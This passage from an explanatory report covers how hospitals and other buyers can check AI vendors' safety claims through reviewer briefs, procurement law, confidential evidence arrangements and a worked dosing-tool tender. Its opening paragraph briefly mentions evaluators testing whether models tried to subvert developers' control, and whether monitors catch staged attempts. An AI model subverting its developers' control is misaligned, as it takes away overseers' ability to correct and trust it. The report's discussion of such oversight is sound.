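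Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the same approach to AI developers by asking evaluators to verify or falsify a company's stated safety claims. One such claim in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. To test it, a reviewer needs to know what share of that use the company records and how often its monitors catch staged attempts.

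Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to verify AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems, because the claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Published evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra is probably right about the largest risks, but a dosing limit is precise enough to verify now. A buyer who can't get a precise claim from a vendor has also learned something important about the product.

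### Ask for the dissent

Panels tend to deliver a single conclusion, which can hide what one member noticed. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw, and each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of spotting it. The buyer has a 16% chance of learning about the flaw if told only the majority view, and an 83% chance if told every reviewer's objections. Some reviews do make individual views public. Feynman's account of NASA's risk estimates appeared as a personal appendix to the commission's report, and the FDA's advisers explain their individual votes in public.

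Dissent can also improve the document under review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument, in a February 2026 report, that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR had seen the passages missing from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences so that readers could see what it had changed its mind about.

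A reviewer can also accept the main conclusion and reject part of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A buyer who asked only whether METR accepted the main conclusion would have missed that.

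Some objections will be wrong, and a reviewer who always finds a problem may be protecting their own reputation. The buyer should therefore ask reviewers for objections that someone can check, and ask them to say what evidence would settle each one.

### A brief for the hired expert

A hospital that hires a reviewer for the dosing tool could attach this page to the contract:

1. Tell us about any income you have had from the vendor or its competitors in the past three years. Accept none from the vendor for a year after you report. We will pay the same fee whatever you conclude.
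2. Before you read the sales material, write down in plain English what the vendor has proved or measured, for which version, and under which assumptions.
3. List what you read in full, what you sampled, what you asked for and did not get, and whom you interviewed without a manager present.
4. Choose a fifth of the vendor's checks at random and repeat them on equipment that the vendor does not control. Report every result.
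5. Count the hazards that remain open, and name the three most likely to hurt a patient here.
6. Give your estimate of the failure rate as a range. If the evidence doesn't support one, write that instead.
7. Write one page making the best case against buying the tool, even if you would buy it.
8. Let the vendor correct errors of fact. Keep your first draft, and show us what you changed and why.
9. If confidentiality forces you to leave something out, tell us whether it affected your conclusion.
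10. Tell us what change to the tool, or to the way we use it, would make your report out of date.

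## What buyers ask for now, and what law and contract let them demand

A reviewer with a good brief still needs the vendor's files. Most buyers have no legal right to see them, and vendors often refuse.

### What American cities asked for and didn't get

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between December 2023 and June 2024 with 19 employees who handle technology purchases in seven American cities. Five of the cities couldn't build AI tools themselves, so they depended heavily on what vendors would tell them.

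Vendors often refused to show city staff their models or training data, to say whether they would train on the city's data, or to break down accuracy by demographic group. Many cited intellectual property, which is a fair reason to protect a model, but a table of error rates by age group reveals almost nothing about how a product works.

Some buyers never asked vendors about accuracy. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, because inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Buyers who did ask often couldn't interpret the reply. A privacy specialist described asking for a standard statistical measure and being unable to tell whether the vendor's figure was good. Vendors also measured performance on their own private data, so buyers could not easily compare products.

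When a vendor refused to disclose information, the outcome depended largely on who could stop the purchase. In one city with a compulsory AI review, an IT director asked about a model's performance, was told this was "proprietary", and rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead. Before talking to vendors, a hospital should therefore decide who can block a purchase.

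Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try a product, and some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city learned that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. Many AI tools never went through a tender, because staff bought cheap subscriptions on a city payment card, accepted donated software or joined another government's contract, or because vendors added AI features to programs the city already used. A standard clause in the tender documents has no effect on tools acquired in these ways.

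Some vendors were more helpful. One disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. But the vendor of a gunshot detector provided no evaluation, so city staff devised their own measures.

Cities can also borrow questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of American local governments. On its AI FactSheet, vendors report what data they trained on, how they tested the system and how it performed. Its Vendor Agreement adds contract terms on incidents and on the buyer's right to monitor and audit. If a vendor claims a proof of safety, the buyer could also ask about the proof's specification, its assumptions and any unfinished steps.

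The researchers found the cities through personal contacts and interviewed no vendors, and the sample leans towards large cities. The interviews show what kinds of refusal occur but not how common each is. They also predate most of the recent growth in AI-written proofs.

### What specialists can verify

Specialists in formal methods have so far concentrated on small, critical components. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists operating-system cores, compilers, cryptography and software that controls access, and notes that the programs around them usually have no proof. One of its examples is Cedar, a language in which Amazon's customers write access rules. Amazon wrote a specification of Cedar in Lean and rigorously tests the working program against it. Confidence in Cedar depends on both the proofs and the tests, so buyers of similar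 software should ask to see both.

Surveys of the field don't settle how far this will spread. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) put 30 questions to 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners. These experts may be optimistic about methods they have built careers on, and they answered before AI systems could write long proofs. A newer report, summarized in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), is about whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. A proof about that infrastructure might help protect a hospital's dosing model from theft, but it would not show that the model proposes the right doses.

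### An advertised proof has to exist

In the United States, a company that advertises proof must have it. Under the Federal Trade Commission's advertising policy, a company that makes claims about evidence, such as "tests prove" or "studies show", is expected to have "at least the advertised level of substantiation". A claim that a tool is "mathematically proven" to respect a dose limit therefore needs a finished proof, and "tests prove errors below one in a million" needs about three million tests without an error.

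The FTC's *Dietary Supplements*, a guide for advertisers, adds that a seller must be able to support every reasonable meaning of an advertisement. Many readers would take "formally verified dosing assistant" to mean that the whole assistant was verified. A proof about one module would not support that reading, even if the seller meant only that module.

A seller needs a reasonable basis for an advertised claim even if the advertisement mentions no particular evidence. According to *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, what counts as reasonable depends mainly on what experts in the field consider reasonable. Claims about health and safety generally need stronger support, and test results should be statistically significant at the 95% level.

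A hospital can't sue under this rule, because only the commission can enforce the federal act behind it. States have their own consumer laws, which Texas used against Pieces Technologies. But any buyer can ask for the file that supports a claim, since the vendor should have had its evidence before it ran the advertisement. If the vendor needs two months to put the file together, it probably didn't have the evidence when it advertised.

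### What the European Union requires, and when

The EU's AI Act requires much more, but most of it does not apply yet. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a provider will have to write technical documentation that covers the system's design, versions, known limits and how people can oversee it. The documentation must include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does this check itself. For many medical devices, a government-authorized private body does it as part of the device's approval. A dosing assistant would normally fall into this group.

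The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready for companies before the duties begin. So if a brochure in December 2026 calls a dosing tool "certified under the AI Act", the vendor can hardly have that certification. The vendor may well have prepared its documentation early, though, and a buyer can ask for it.

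Some duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the delay does not cover general-purpose models. Their developers must tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. If the dosing assistant runs on such a model, the vendor should have this information, and the hospital can ask what it did about the limits. The EU's medical device law also forbids misleading claims about a device's safety or performance. It requires the manufacturer to state the device's intended purpose, which the hospital should compare with the brochure.

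Even when the Act applies in full, the buyer will receive only instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The full technical file is for the authorities. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and other evidence has proved insufficient.

The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires public buyers to choose award criteria that they can verify and, in case of doubt, to check the information that bidders supply. An official who gives a bid ten points for being "formally verified" without checking may be breaking that rule. Public buyers also have little freedom to change a contract substantially after signing it, so they should put their requests in the tender documents.

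From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules, which cover software, will also let courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if an injured person presents a plausible case. The rules help patients more than hospitals, and only after harm has occurred.

### The American government as a buyer

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for American federal agencies, introduced a contract clause for language models in October 2026. It took effect on the 19th, with changes that industry groups had requested, as Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The clause binds only companies that sign contracts containing it.

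*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the policy's main terms. The government may run its own automated tests of a model for safety, truthfulness and other qualities, and may suspend use at any time. The contractor must report any change that significantly weakens safeguards or performance within seven calendar days. If the government ends a contract because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value.

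The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors must report a material breach within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's own documents, including terms that users accept with a click. Private buyers would benefit from a similar override, because without one a vendor can use its online terms to take back what it promised in the contract.

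The contractor promises only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy, so an agency that wants a proof or a maximum failure rate has to add its own term. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance on buying AI supports White House directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An official might want to have an AI system assess a vendor's proof, but no federal purchasing rule yet governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

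Regulators can therefore compel a good deal that buyers have to bargain for.

| Evidence | What a regulator can compel | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an advertised claim | The FTC can order a company to produce documents in an investigation. | Ask for it, or sue and seek it through the court |
| Technical file and test records | EU medical-device authorities can demand them now, and AI Act authorities once the high-risk duties apply. | Make delivery a condition of sale |
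| Source code | AI Act authorities can demand it if other evidence is insufficient. | Negotiate access for a reviewer |
| Results on the buyer's own cases | Authorities can test a product, but seldom on one hospital's patients. | Make a trial a condition of sale |
| Changes after approval | A manufacturer needs approval for significant changes to many medical devices. | Require notice and time to retest |

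### Showing evidence without giving away secrets

Vendors will answer many of these requests by citing trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties in connection with the June draft of GSA's clause. The objection is reasonable for source code and model parameters, which a competitor could copy, but weak for the number of tests, the definition of an error or a plain-English statement of the theorem. A buyer can ask the vendor to mark the items that are truly secret and then offer one of five arrangements for them.

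The simplest option is a reading room, where a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement studies the files on a vendor-supplied computer and takes no copies away. American courts use similar arrangements in software disputes. The review mainly takes a few days of a specialist's time. However, the files in the room may not match the product. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, inspected the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. The reviewer should therefore build the product from the files in the room and compare its fingerprint with that of the delivered file.

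With escrow, an independent company (the escrow agent) stores a copy of the code, proof and test records, and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a serious accident. This stops the vendor from losing or altering the evidence later, but it doesn't prove that the product is safe. Businesses have used escrow for decades, and a basic agreement commonly costs a few thousand dollars a year. It's worth paying extra for the agent to rebuild the product once from the stored copy to check that it's complete, because nobody can use an incomplete one.

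A neutral tester takes the product from the vendor and secret test cases from the buyer, and shows neither side the other's material. The test measures how often one version failed on those cases. Testing laboratories have long done this kind of work, but marking the answers is expensive. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours.

If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the tester can't see which version is answering. On some machines, the processor calculates a program's fingerprint when the program loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The tester records the fingerprint, and the hospital can later check that its own service reports the same one. This shows which program ran, but not whether the program is any good. Large cloud companies already rent out such machines, and the protection usually slows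 a language model by only a few per cent. But in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys, including ones that Intel processors use for these signatures. A vendor has that kind of access to its own servers, so a third party should host the machine.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on trusting a processor. The vendor publishes a code that commits it to one secret model, then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters. But producing a proof is slow, and in 2024 it took researchers up to 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would take 104 days to cover 10,000 tests. Newer systems are faster, but for large models the method is still closer to research than to a normal purchase.

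Researchers showed in 2024 that the same mathematics lets someone show they have a valid Lean proof of a public theorem without revealing the proof, though their prototype could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's main library. The theorem must stay public, which suits a buyer. Oechsner and colleagues found that the software for zero-knowledge proofs can also contain errors.

For most hospitals, a reading room for the proof and a neutral tester for the model should be enough. Signed fingerprints are worth adding when the vendor hosts the model.

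### A hospital tender

Suppose a hospital wants a dosing assistant to make 400 proposals a day for adult inpatients. In its brochure, one bidder calls its product "formally verified, with errors below one in a million". The bidder has a proof about the module that enforces dose limits, and has run 10,000 tests without an error.

The hospital first asks exactly what the vendor has verified. The vendor gives a good answer: it has proved a property of the dose-limit module but has no proof about the language model that proposes the doses. "The whole platform, end to end" would be a bad answer, since nobody can write a complete specification for a tool that interprets doctors' notes. Because the proof covers only the dose-limit module, the phrase "formally verified assistant" is removed from the offer.

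Next, the hospital requests the theorem and its assumptions in plain English. If the vendor called these confidential, the hospital would have nothing to rely on. In a one-page reply, the vendor states that the module blocks any proposal that would take a patient above the daily maximum in the hospital's drug table, provided the record lists all earlier doses and every proposal passes through the module.

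The pharmacists who read this page notice two things the engineers had not mentioned. The module follows the drug table even if somebody has typed 40 grams instead of 4, so a pharmacist will have to check and sign the table after every change. The theorem also sets no minimum, so the module would pass an antibiotic dose too small to work.

The hospital asks that its reviewer rerun the check to confirm that the proof exists. A certificate or a video of a successful run would not be enough. The vendor offers two days in a reading room, where the reviewer reruns the check and matches the fingerprint to the file in the offer.

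The hospital then asks where "one in a million" comes from, because 10,000 clean tests support only "below 3 in 10,000". A good answer shows the calculation, even if it is wrong, instead of just saying "Our data scientists calculated it". The vendor had assumed that the module would stop all but one in 300 of the model's errors, so it divided 3 in 10,000 by 300.

But the module stops only doses above the maximum. It lets through every underdose, every wrong drug within its limit and every dose that is too high only for a patient with weak kidneys. Dividing by 300 is therefore unjustified for those errors, and the vendor withdraws the figure.

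Finally, the vendor describes its tests in detail, since the hospital would learn very little from "We used a representative sample." The vendor took one proposal from version 3.2 for each of 10,000 adult patients at two named hospitals. Two pharmacists judged the proposals by a definition of error that the vendor had written beforehand, and they caught 48 of 50 planted errors. The vendor confirms in writing that there were no other runs.

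The hospital also asks for a trial on its own wards before it pays. Some vendors' licences forbid customers to test the product or publish the results, but a vendor that insisted on such terms would lose this sale. This vendor agrees to a silent trial, in which doctors never see the tool's proposals and pharmacists judge one proposal for each of 3,000 patients. The two sides agree in advance that four or more errors will end the sale. A tool with a true error rate of 3 in 10,000 would make that many errors in only about 1% of such trials, while a tool with ten times that rate would do so in about 98%.

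The pharmacists find one error, an excessive dose for a patient on dialysis. The tool passes, but the hospital excludes dialysis patients until the vendor has tested the tool on more of them. The hospital still counts the error, which, combined with the vendor's tests, makes one error in 13,000 cases and supports an error rate below 4 in 10,000. At 400 proposals a day, the pharmacists might have to catch as many as 58 wrong proposals a year, compared with about one every seven years under the brochure's figure.

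The bad answer about updates is that they install automatically and always improve the product. GSA's seven days would be too slow here, since the tool could make 2,800 proposals before the hospital heard about a harmful change. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) suggests that private buyers copy another part of GSA's clause, under which the buyer is told of a model change, gets access to the new model and runs its own tests. The vendor agrees to give 30 days' notice and to keep the old version running during that time. The company that supplies its language model has made it the same promise, without which the vendor's own promise would be worth little.

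The hospital can reduce the work of retesting by running both versions on the 3,000 stored cases, which the vendor has never seen. If the versions disagree on 60 of them, the pharmacists need to read only those 60. They should add fresh cases each time, because the new version may fail on patients unlike those in the old set. The vendor must also rerun the proof if the module's file has changed.

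When the hospital asks about incidents, a good answer is a dated list of errors at other hospitals and what the vendor did about each. The vendor provides one and promises to report any new serious error, at any customer, within 72 hours. "We have never had one" would be a bad answer unless the vendor could explain how it would find out about an incident.

The last request is for a remedy. Many standard contracts disclaim all warranties, limit refunds to a few months' fees and state that the contract is the entire agreement, which can make every promise in the brochure unenforceable. The hospital wants the contract to include the claim as a warranty and to let it suspend the tool without paying for that time. It also wants a set number of errors to trigger a remedy without any argument about fault. At 4 errors in 10,000, the hospital should see about 15 wrong proposals a quarter, and 25 or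 more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the pharmacists record 25, the vendor must investigate at its own expense, and the hospital may leave with a refund for that quarter.

A single hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues often felt they had too little. A hospital in that position can join with others, or buy the tool for one ward for three months with the right to leave. It should not give up the written claim, which costs an honest vendor nothing. For this tender, the claim might read:

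"This warranty covers version 3.2 of the assistant, used for adult inpatients who are not on dialysis. We have proved that its dose-limit module, the file whose fingerprint is attached, blocks every proposal above the daily maximum in the hospital's signed drug table. The proof assumes that the record lists all earlier doses and that every proposal passes through the module. We have not proved that the proposed doses are correct. In tests on 13,000 patients, one proposal was wrong. We warrant an error rate below 4 in 10,000 before the pharmacist's check, on wards like those in the tests. This warranty will cover a new version only after the hospital has retested it and accepted it in writing."
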